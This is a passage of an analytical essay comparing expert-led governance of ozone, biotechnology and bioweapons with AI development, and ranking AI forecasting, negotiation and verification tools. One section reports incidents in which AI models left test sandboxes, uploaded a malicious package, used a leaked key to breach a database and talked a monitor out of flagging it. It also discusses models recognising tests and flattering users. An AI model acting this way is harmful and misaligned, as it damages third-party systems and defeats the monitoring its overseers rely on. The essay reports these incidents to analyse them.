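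The US government had an unusually easy choice. The Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the Montreal Protocol would cost the country about $21 billion and bring benefits of about $3.6 trillion, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. It estimated a benefit of about $1.4 trillion even if no other country acted. These estimates are rough, but acting alone would still have been worthwhile if either the cost or the benefit was wrong by a factor of ten.

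Surveys have since found that many people confuse the ozone hole with global warming, so the public's alarm helped even though its understanding was poor. This supports the claim that widespread understanding isn't necessary, but it also suggests that experts can't do entirely without the public.

### The Soviet programme: experts who knew and went ahead

The Biological Weapons Convention came into force on 26 March 1975, a month after the Asilomar meeting. *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences* (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025) contrasts the meeting, which individual scientists organised, with the treaty, which states negotiated. The Soviet Union joined the treaty and secretly broke it. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a leading molecular biologist, had urged the Soviet leadership to use the new genetic techniques for weapons. Biopreparat, an officially civilian organisation, ran much of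 the work. Tens of thousands of people eventually took part in the programme, which turned smallpox, plague and anthrax into weapons.

In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned how large the Soviet biological weapons programme was only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989.

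These scientists understood the danger of their work about as well as anyone could. They shared beliefs about causes and standards of evidence, as Haas's experts do, but they served a different goal. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, later said he had believed that the United States was running a secret programme too. The United States had ended its programme in 1969, but the treaty included no inspections that could have shown this.

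Asilomar offered no protection against any of this. *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas* calls the possible use of recombinant DNA in weapons one of the most significant but under-studied aspects of the meeting. Rules for careful laboratories do little to stop a government that wants the dangerous result. Secrecy let a small group work without public interference, but it also kept out anyone who might have stopped them.

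### Does AI development meet the conditions?

AI resembles the more successful cases in one way: few organisations matter. Six companies signed the White House accord of September 2026. Nvidia designs most AI chips, Taiwan's TSMC makes nearly all the most advanced ones, and the Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the machines that print their finest patterns. A few dozen executives and officials could change a great deal.

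Chip suppliers can restrict who gets computing power, but they can't make anyone's model aligned, and Nvidia's chief executive wants developers to go faster. As the technology spreads, more companies will be able to build dangerous systems. If alignment were cheap, the leading companies could publish their method, and most of their followers would have reason to use it. If it remained expensive, each new competitor would add to the risk that someone skips it.

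Researchers also agree much less about AI than atmospheric chemists came to agree about ozone. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023. Depending on the wording of the question, between 38% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction, but the typical estimate was about 5%. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared computer science's highest prize for the work behind modern AI, yet Hinton and Bengio have warned of extinction while LeCun has dismissed the idea. Some experts haven't encountered the arguments. In Severin Field's 2025 survey of 111 AI experts, only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all have reason to seek power and resources.

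Scientific consensus can take generations. An essay from the blog Planned Obsolescence points out that Svante Arrhenius estimated how much human carbon emissions would warm the Earth in 1896, probably about 80 years before scientists reached anything like a consensus. The essay mostly defends the strict standards of evidence that make science slow, because looser ones would let cranks influence policy too. But AI changes so quickly that results soon go out of date. A trial by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, found that early-2025 AI tools seemed to slow programmers down. When researchers tried to test late-2025 tools, the trial's design stopped working because some participants dropped out or changed their tasks to avoid working without AI.

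The essay argues that a consensus could still form in time. Researchers no longer have to speculate about whether AI agents will lie or work around safeguards, since they have thousands of public examples. Fast AI progress could therefore bring both danger and agreement sooner.

### Can developers tell whether their own systems are safe?

Even a united group of experts would need to know whether its safety methods worked. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its models had broken into real computer systems during security tests. The test instructions said that the models had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them. In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public repository from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used a password or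 key leaked from one of them to enter a security company's database.

Anthropic had said in July that the incidents were closer to operational failures, because the models kept describing the internet as a simulation. It now concluded that the models had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on. Its tests before release had not revealed misalignment this severe. One kind of monitor would also have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning persuaded the monitor that nothing real was at stake. The models never pursued a goal beyond their assigned task or tried to hide what they had done, so the incidents were far from an attempt at takeover. But Anthropic said that designing tests that show how a system will behave in actual use is an open research problem.

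Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low rather than very low", citing increased uncertainty after the incidents. An expert group should lower its confidence when it finds such evidence, but the models were already in use when the company learned that it had been too confident in its earlier rating.

Another difficulty is that models increasingly notice when someone is testing them. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports on tests in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an environment meant to isolate a model. Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5. But it was also more likely than other recent Claude models to say it suspected a test, which Anthropic says makes its real-world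 behaviour harder to predict.

As an extreme example, suppose a model recognised nine in ten tests and behaved perfectly in all of those. If it failed 3.1% of all the tests, it would have failed 31% of the ones it took to be real situations.

The true effect may be much smaller. Anthropic wrote that the internal states of another model, Sonnet 5, seemed largely able to distinguish tests from real use, but that this had so far changed its behaviour only modestly. For Mythos 5.2, the size of the effect is less clear. The blogger cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, notes that the company's analysis found that awareness of a test shaped a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. But the analysis offered little estimate of how this awareness changed the model's behaviour.

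Outside experts have raised similar doubts without calling the models dangerous. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's assessment of an earlier model, Opus 4.6, and warned that the model's awareness of being tested might have weakened the results. It also noted minor misbehaviour that the assessment had missed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, calls the company's risk ratings "a function of vibes", though he tentatively agrees that the risk from misalignment remains low.

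Some failures have nothing to do with the difficulty of alignment, because people can know how to prevent a danger and still leave the protection off. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes an eleven-month gap in safeguards that the company already had.

### When experts lack power or permission

Experts who judge the danger correctly can still be unable to act on it. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with the board. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. The board did not give safety as its reason, but its legal authority over the company was not enough to make the dismissal last once staff and investors opposed it.

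Financial interests can also affect experts' judgement. Many of the people who know most about the leading models work for the companies that sell them and own shares in those companies. Independent reviewers help, but they depend on the companies for access. METR's investigation of Anthropic's four incidents was initially planned for eight weeks, and either side could decline to extend it.

Public consent matters more when a policy requires greater sacrifice. Economists widely recommend taxing carbon, but the French government abandoned a planned rise in fuel taxes in December 2018 after weeks of mass protests. A long, costly slowdown of AI could meet the same resistance, even if the experts' reasons were sound. To accept it, voters would need to trust the people proposing it, though they wouldn't need to understand alignment.

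A small group may also lack the right to decide for everyone else. Experts can estimate a risk, but they can't settle by expertise alone how much risk others should bear, or whose goals an aligned superintelligence should serve. Shortly before Asilomar, Kenneth Quade of Pembine, Wisconsin, raised a similar concern in a letter to Paul Berg. In the letter, quoted in *Shifting Values and Shifting Risks*, he recalled scientists' earlier warnings that the public should begin to discuss the moral and political implications of genetic engineering.

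In 1976, just as scientists seemed to be reaching agreement on recombinant DNA, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, reopened the question. *Asilomar Goes Underground* describes how the council treated it as a matter of public health instead of national research policy. A board of local residents heard evidence from both sides for about four months, then recommended allowing the research under the NIH guidelines with some extra safeguards. The city made the board's recommendations law in February 1977. Most people in Cambridge probably still couldn't have explained recombinant DNA, but people outside the field had examined the scientists' case on their behalf.

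## How much priority should tools for better reasoning have?

Some people who work on AI risk want to use AI to improve societal epistemics. They propose tools that check facts, forecast events or help rivals negotiate, and hope to have them ready before AI becomes too dangerous to control. But anyone who builds such a tool could have worked on alignment, verification or legislation instead. The choice depends on the bottleneck, the factor whose improvement would currently do most to raise the chance of a good outcome.

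### Which obstacles would knowledge remove?

| Obstacle | Would knowledge remove it? | Whose knowledge matters most |
|---|---|---|
| Unsolved technical problems | Yes, because knowledge is what's missing | Alignment researchers |
| Poor measurement of risk | Largely, if someone invents better tests | Developers and outside evaluators |
| Mistrust between rivals | Partly, if each can check what the other is doing | Governments and inspectors |
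| Private incentives | Not by itself, though it can show which incentives to change | Lawmakers and regulators |
| Power | Sometimes, if people refuse to help with a power grab | Soldiers, officials and voters |
| Weak state capacity | Only a little, since agencies also need staff, money and legal authority | Officials |
| Lack of a public mandate | Partly, if people learn what they could demand and from whom | Voters |

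Most of these obstacles call for specialist knowledge. Even if every voter understood AI takeover perfectly, researchers would be no closer to a reliable alignment method or to a test that a model can't distinguish from real use, and inspectors would still need access to a rival's datacentres. Public knowledge matters most for a public mandate, but even there lack of awareness isn't the main problem, since many Americans already worry about AI but few base their vote on it.

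### How much depends on the link between recognition and agreement

Suppose a safe outcome requires four things. Decision makers must recognise the danger, rivals must agree to hold back, those rivals must implement the agreement, and the safety methods must work. The table gives an invented probability for each condition, assuming the earlier ones hold.

| | Recognition | Agreement | Implementation | Technical success | All four |
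|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 3% |
| Better recognition only | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 5.4% |
| Better agreement only | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 6% |
| Better recognition that also helps agreement | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 9% |

These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones. If better recognition has no effect on agreement, working on agreement directly is slightly better in this example. But if better recognition also raised the chance of agreement from 0.3 to above about 0.33, working on recognition would be better.

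The dispute over epistemic tools is largely about how strong this link is. Finnveden thinks calibrated beliefs would more than halve the chance of takeover, which implies a strong link. Those who think well-informed rivals would race anyway expect a weak one. The link could be negative if governments learned about AI's military advantages along with its danger. If that lowered the chance of agreement below about 0.17, better recognition would do more harm than good.

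*Good AI Epistemics as an Offramp from the Intelligence Explosion* describes how better reasoning by AI systems might improve safety. Decision makers already take advice from these systems. If the systems reasoned well, they would recognize that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly builds ever more capable successors, was likely and dangerous, and would advise against it. People who trusted the advice for good reason could then coordinate around it. In game theory terms, trusted advice could create common knowledge if each side knew what advice the other was getting.

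The essay also describes how this could fail. Developers have an incentive to train their models not to voice concerns about AI development. Models may flatter users instead of serving their long-term interests. Different groups may listen to different models, so some hold back while others race. This problem seems especially serious between the United States and China, since neither government is likely to trust a model that the other side built.

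### What would the tools do?

In *Using AI to enhance societal decision making*, the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours divides the most promising tools into two kinds. Epistemic tools help people understand what is true and what is likely to happen. Coordination tools help groups work together even if their interests compete. Tools for a specific threat, such as AI that automates alignment research, belong to a separate category.

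Forethought's *Design sketches for a more sensible world* (2026) describes about 20 possible tools, including these:

| Tool | What it would do | Condition it might improve |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability tracking | Show how often a source has been right about a subject | Recognition |
| Forecasting on demand | Estimate the chance of an event as well as the best human forecasters | Recognition |
| Automated negotiation | Search for deals on each side's behalf, using information that neither reveals to the other | Agreement |
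| Confidential monitoring | Check that parties are keeping a deal without exposing their secrets | Agreement and implementation |
| Automated arbitration | Settle disputes quickly, cheaply and neutrally | Implementation |

*AI for Cultural Enlightenment* also matches tools to obstacles. It recommends reliability tracking to improve political debate, and negotiation and monitoring tools to address race dynamics. A fact checker for social media and a monitoring device for a treaty do very different jobs, so success with one is little reason to expect success with the other.

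### The case for making them a priority

Raymond Douglas (2025), in *‘AI for societal uplift’ as a path to victory*, makes the most ambitious case for prioritizing tools for better reasoning. He argues that almost nobody wants the world to end, so if people destroy it, the cause will be poor reasoning, poor coordination or badly steered institutions. Above some threshold of competence, which may be high, a society could largely eliminate the risks it creates for itself and put off solving alignment for as long as necessary. More advanced AI brings more danger, but it could also provide the tools to reach that threshold. Douglas thinks work toward this threshold might deserve even higher priority than technical alignment research.

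Building tools for better reasoning has some practical advantages. People can build many of them without anyone's permission, whereas a treaty needs the consent of governments that may not want it. Partial success is still useful, and a society that reasons better may invest more in reasoning well.

Douglas acknowledges several difficulties. He expects adoption to be hardest in areas such as international coordination and democratic oversight. Some people would knowingly accept a large risk from AI for the chance of a medical breakthrough that saves their family. Governments may need more power to prevent disasters, and citizens may need more power to control their governments. Because a dictatorship could also stop a society from destroying itself, Douglas adds that the society must stay anchored to what is good, which he considers the tricky part.

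One reader asked him why better tools wouldn't produce a few well-coordinated factions, each mistaken about something important and all in conflict with each other. Olson's theory suggests a similar worry. Easier coordination would help ten firms organise against 100 million citizens, as well as helping those citizens organise against a risk. The citizens might gain more, because organising was so much harder for them before. However, *Epistemics and coordination*, a broadly supportive essay from July 2026, warns that small groups may benefit first. Running powerful AI at scale costs money, so the benefits will go mainly to people who can afford the computing power, and some of them may use it to collude.

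80,000 Hours is more guarded than Douglas. It would like perhaps a few hundred more people to work on these tools, preferably thoughtful and entrepreneurial ones. It warns that some of the work will achieve very little and some could do harm. It lists AI-enhanced decision making among its "emerging priorities" and power-seeking AI among its "core problems".

### Would companies build the tools anyway?

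80,000 Hours partly accepts the objection that people who want to reduce AI risk might do better to leave useful tools to the market, since somebody can probably make money from them. But it replies that there is often a long delay between being able to build something and having it in use. Researchers had proved the technology behind mRNA vaccines by the mid-2000s, but the first COVID-19 vaccines of this type arrived only in late 2020. Companies also have more reason to build some tools than others, because fewer customers will pay for help with a difficult ethical question than for financial forecasts.

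A company can also sell a model that reasons badly in ways customers don't notice. In its *Request for Proposals*, the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving expected AI companies to correct glaring factual errors on their own. It expected subtler errors and biases to remain if they didn't hurt sales, and wanted to fund research on those.

Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* (2026) argues that the quality of AI models was the main constraint on tools for better reasoning in 2024 but no longer is. By 2026, many useful tools could probably have worked with existing models but lacked serious development effort. That bottleneck should shift as AI does more of the development. Anyone with enough computing power could then build a strong tool quickly, and the hard parts would be getting people to trust the right tools and finding ways to judge whether a tool's answers are true.

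This argument supports some kinds of early work more than others. There is little point in spending two years on software that an AI system may soon write in a week, but collecting records of good human judgement, setting up independent audits and earning the trust of officials will still take time. Forethought also worries about "trust lock-in", where people come to rely on a poor or biased tool that keeps recommending itself. If that risk is real, making a trustworthy tool available early has some value, even if a company would have built an equally capable one a year later.

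Two further objections are that work on these tools could speed up dangerous AI and that people could misuse them. A system that excels at forecasting may also excel at planning, which could make it more dangerous. 80,000 Hours and Coefficient Giving reply that their field is tiny compared with the rest of AI development, and that builders can favour safer projects such as fact checkers. This reply is good while the field remains small, but weaker if the field grows into the major strategy that Douglas imagines.

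On misuse, 80,000 Hours guesses that few people have truly malicious intentions, and that most harmful decisions come from misunderstanding or failed cooperation. It recommends making the tools widely available so that no single group gains a dangerous advantage. The guess that few people are malicious is less reassuring about power grabs, because one small group with bad intentions could be enough to carry one out.

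### What have such tools achieved so far?

The best evidence of large-scale use comes from Community Notes, where users of the social network X add context to misleading posts. X shows a note widely only if users who normally disagree with each other rate it helpful. Since September 2025, outsiders and X's sister company SpaceXAI have been able to run AI systems that write notes, but people still rate them.

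Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026) report in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* that AI writers helped raise the daily number of helpful notes by 86% in about a year. In June 2026, SpaceXAI's own writer produced 52% of notes shown. Among posts with a helpful note, 42% had only AI-written notes, so many of those posts might otherwise have had none. The researchers work for SpaceXAI, and a comparison over time can't rule out other causes of the increase. But X publishes the data and the code that decides which notes appear, so outsiders can check much of this.

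An independent test also had encouraging results. *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (Li and Bakker, 2026) reports a three-month test of the researchers' own AI writer on X, comparing its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human ones using more than 108,000 ratings. Politically neutral and left-leaning users rated the AI notes about 0.10 higher than the human notes on a scale from 0 to 1, while right-leaning users rated them only about 0.01 higher. The advantage was clearest on subjects with well-established authorities, such as health, but AI takeover has no such authority.

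Notes seem to affect behaviour too. Miller and colleagues cite research in which reposts of a misleading post fell by 46% after a note appeared on it. That effect is much larger than those of most information campaigns described earlier, perhaps because the correction appears just when someone is deciding whether to share the post. But an AI company could lose far more by slowing down than a user loses by not sharing a post.

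Forecasting tools have a less clear record. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) cites 2025 research in which expert human forecasters still beat the best language models. In *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (2026), Ding, Guo and Xu had four leading models predict all 104 matches of the tournament. None beat the betting market's Brier score, which measures how far probabilities are from what happened. Companies have released stronger models since then, and a tool doesn't have to beat a busy betting market to be useful on questions that have no market.

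The four models, from four rival companies, also picked the same result as most likely in 92% of matches. This suggests advice from different models might not differ as much as some people fear, at least on questions with plenty of public evidence. Their agreement also means they could all make the same mistake.

AI mediators have helped groups draft statements, but it's less clear that they help people agree. *Habermolt* (2026) describes a large British study in which people preferred the consensus statements of an AI mediator, the Habermas Machine, to those of human mediators. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026), 879 people discussed how to divide real money among charities. AI facilitation did not significantly improve consensus, although participants consistently preferred it. The researchers also found signs that the AI had steered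 the discussions. People may therefore like and trust a coordination tool even when it isn't helping them coordinate.

### Do better forecasts change decisions?

A tool can be accurate and popular without changing what anyone does. In *Forecasting is way overrated and we should stop funding it*, a formerly top-ranked forecaster on the prediction site Manifold estimates that donors in the effective altruism movement have spent nearly $100 million on forecasting. That is more than AI super PACs spent on the 2026 congressional races. The forecaster argues that this money has achieved little, while the same donors' other spending has contributed to AI laws that passed or almost passed and has saved about 200,000 lives from malaria.

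The chief executive of the Forecasting Research Institute, which received some of the money, replied that its research had informed very important decisions but that many of the details were confidential. The chief executive compared forecasting with think tanks' work, whose influence is also hard to measure, and acknowledged "a lot of genuine uncertainty" about its future impact. An academic on another forecasting project was running a randomised trial of whether forecasts improve decisions, and knew of no others.

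The critic is right to ask for evidence, though the comparison with malaria nets is unfair because the benefits of nets are unusually easy to count. A forecast that prevented one disastrous decision could be worth far more than $100 million, and nobody might ever know. But the same could be said of almost any research, so donors still need some way to tell useful forecasting from forecasting that people merely enjoy.

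Funders have been moving in different directions. Coefficient Giving had intended to award $8–10 million for AI tools for forecasting and sound reasoning, but announced in February 2026 that it would support fewer projects than planned. It closed its Forecasting Fund on 30 March, though it still makes important forecasting grants through other funds. Yet by July, *Epistemics and coordination* was reporting that money was pouring into AI for epistemics and coordination.

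### Would they arrive in time?

These tools can help only if people use them before the crucial decisions. Suppose one such decision is equally likely to come in any of the next 36 months, and a tool will be ready in 24. The tool has a one-in-three chance of being ready in time. Finishing it three months earlier would raise that to about 42%. But if the decision will certainly come within a year, the tool would still be too late even if it were finished three months earlier.

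This is a serious objection in December 2026. Amodei estimates that AI agents could become able to take over the internet as soon as three months from now, and large institutions seldom change how they make decisions that quickly. Douglas accepts that his strategy fails if AI progress is very fast. He thinks it could succeed at the pace he saw in 2025, partly because existing models were already good enough for the tools that everybody would need. The tools that require more advanced AI, such as those for international negotiation or oversight of AI companies, need only a few users.

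That reply is a reason to prioritise tools for small groups over tools for the public. A few dozen negotiators could learn to use a new system in weeks, while changing how millions of voters get their information could take years. One reader of *Epistemics and coordination* similarly argued that it makes more sense to focus on the executive branch or individual members of Congress than on the general public.

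### Would the people who most need them use them?

The people whose mistakes matter most may be the least interested in correcting them. If Yudkowsky is right that AI companies select leaders for optimism, those leaders could ignore a tool whose output contradicted their views. *Epistemics and coordination* adds that governments and courts deliberately limit the information they consider, and that democratic oversight and international diplomacy are designed to resist new technological fads. Some of this caution is justified, because people have often used clever arguments to support bad causes.

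A public record of accurate predictions might overcome some of the resistance. The Israeli officer who told an analyst that her warning sounded "imaginary" had only his own opinion of her to rely on. He might have found it harder to dismiss a system with hundreds of published forecasts. But most of those forecasts would be about ordinary events, and an official could reasonably doubt that the record applied to something unprecedented, such as an AI takeover.

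Another of Douglas's readers compared AI with the internet. In 1980, the reader would have expected the internet to improve coordination and decision-making more than AI models like those of 2025, but it turned out to be "not great at this". Someone else replied that the early internet had encouraged a good deal of cooperation, and that the trouble began when companies started to maximise engagement and found that anger increased it. Commercial and political pressures could push AI the same way.

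Douglas expects AI to make things both better and worse by default. He hopes it will turn out better than the internet did because the heads of AI companies worry about causing extinction, whereas the heads of social media companies may not have minded doing some harm. He also points out that a small number of people control AI, and that much of the work is helping a few powerful decision makers. These are reasons to build tools for particular decisions, but they offer little reassurance about AI's effect on public debate.

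### How do the tools compare with other work?

In the four-condition example, raising the chance of any one condition by a tenth of its value raises the overall chance by a tenth. Raising the chance of agreement by three percentage points therefore helps as much as raising the chance of recognition by five. A donor would want to know which condition's chance a million dollars could raise by the largest proportion, but nobody has good data on this, so any ranking is a matter of judgement.

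Technical research could also make AI safe without an agreement, an advantage the example leaves out. Suppose researchers have a separate 10% chance of making the alignment tax so low that companies accept it unprompted. Raising that chance to 13% would do more good than raising recognition from 0.5 to 0.9, if recognition has no effect on agreement. If better recognition also raised agreement to 0.5, the researchers' chance would have to reach about 16% to do as much good.

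Of the tools, verification has the strongest claim to priority. It can make restraint worthwhile even if nobody learns anything new about the danger, and there is little commercial demand for verification tools. Verification is also essential to *AI 2040*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project calls a recommendation and not a prediction. In it, the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Rodriguez and Cox, introducing a video about the scenario, explain that the two countries make a verified deal to ban runaway intelligence explosions and spend a cautious decade solving alignment. A forecasting tool might help make the two governments want such a deal, but they couldn't rely on the deal without a way to check compliance.

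Legislation could make implementation more likely by giving an agency staff, money and the power to inspect companies. Campaigners for a law to slow AI can't yet show better results than forecasters. But a law could bind companies whose leaders never accept the danger, which no epistemic tool can do.

On present evidence, it is reasonable to rank technical research, verification, and the legal powers to enforce an agreement first, better measurement of risk and forecasts for particular officials second, and general tools for the public last. This ranking is compatible with 80,000 Hours' call for a few hundred more people, particularly if many of them work on verification. It is hard to reconcile with Douglas's suggestion that tools for better reasoning might deserve higher priority than alignment research. Better evidence that these tools affect important decisions could change this ranking.

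Several developments could change this ranking. If randomised trials showed that officials who received AI forecasts made different and better decisions, forecasting would deserve much more money. If AI progress slowed, tools that take years to spread would deserve higher priority. A cheap and reliable alignment method would make nearly all the tools less urgent.

The most useful evidence would show whether recognizing the danger leads rivals to agree to hold back. Researchers could ask pairs of experienced negotiators to play rival governments in an AI race, and give half the pairs the same trusted assessment of both the danger and the benefits of winning. If those pairs agreed to hold back much more often than the others, there would be a good case for giving epistemic tools higher priority. If they raced just as often, funding would probably do more good in verification.
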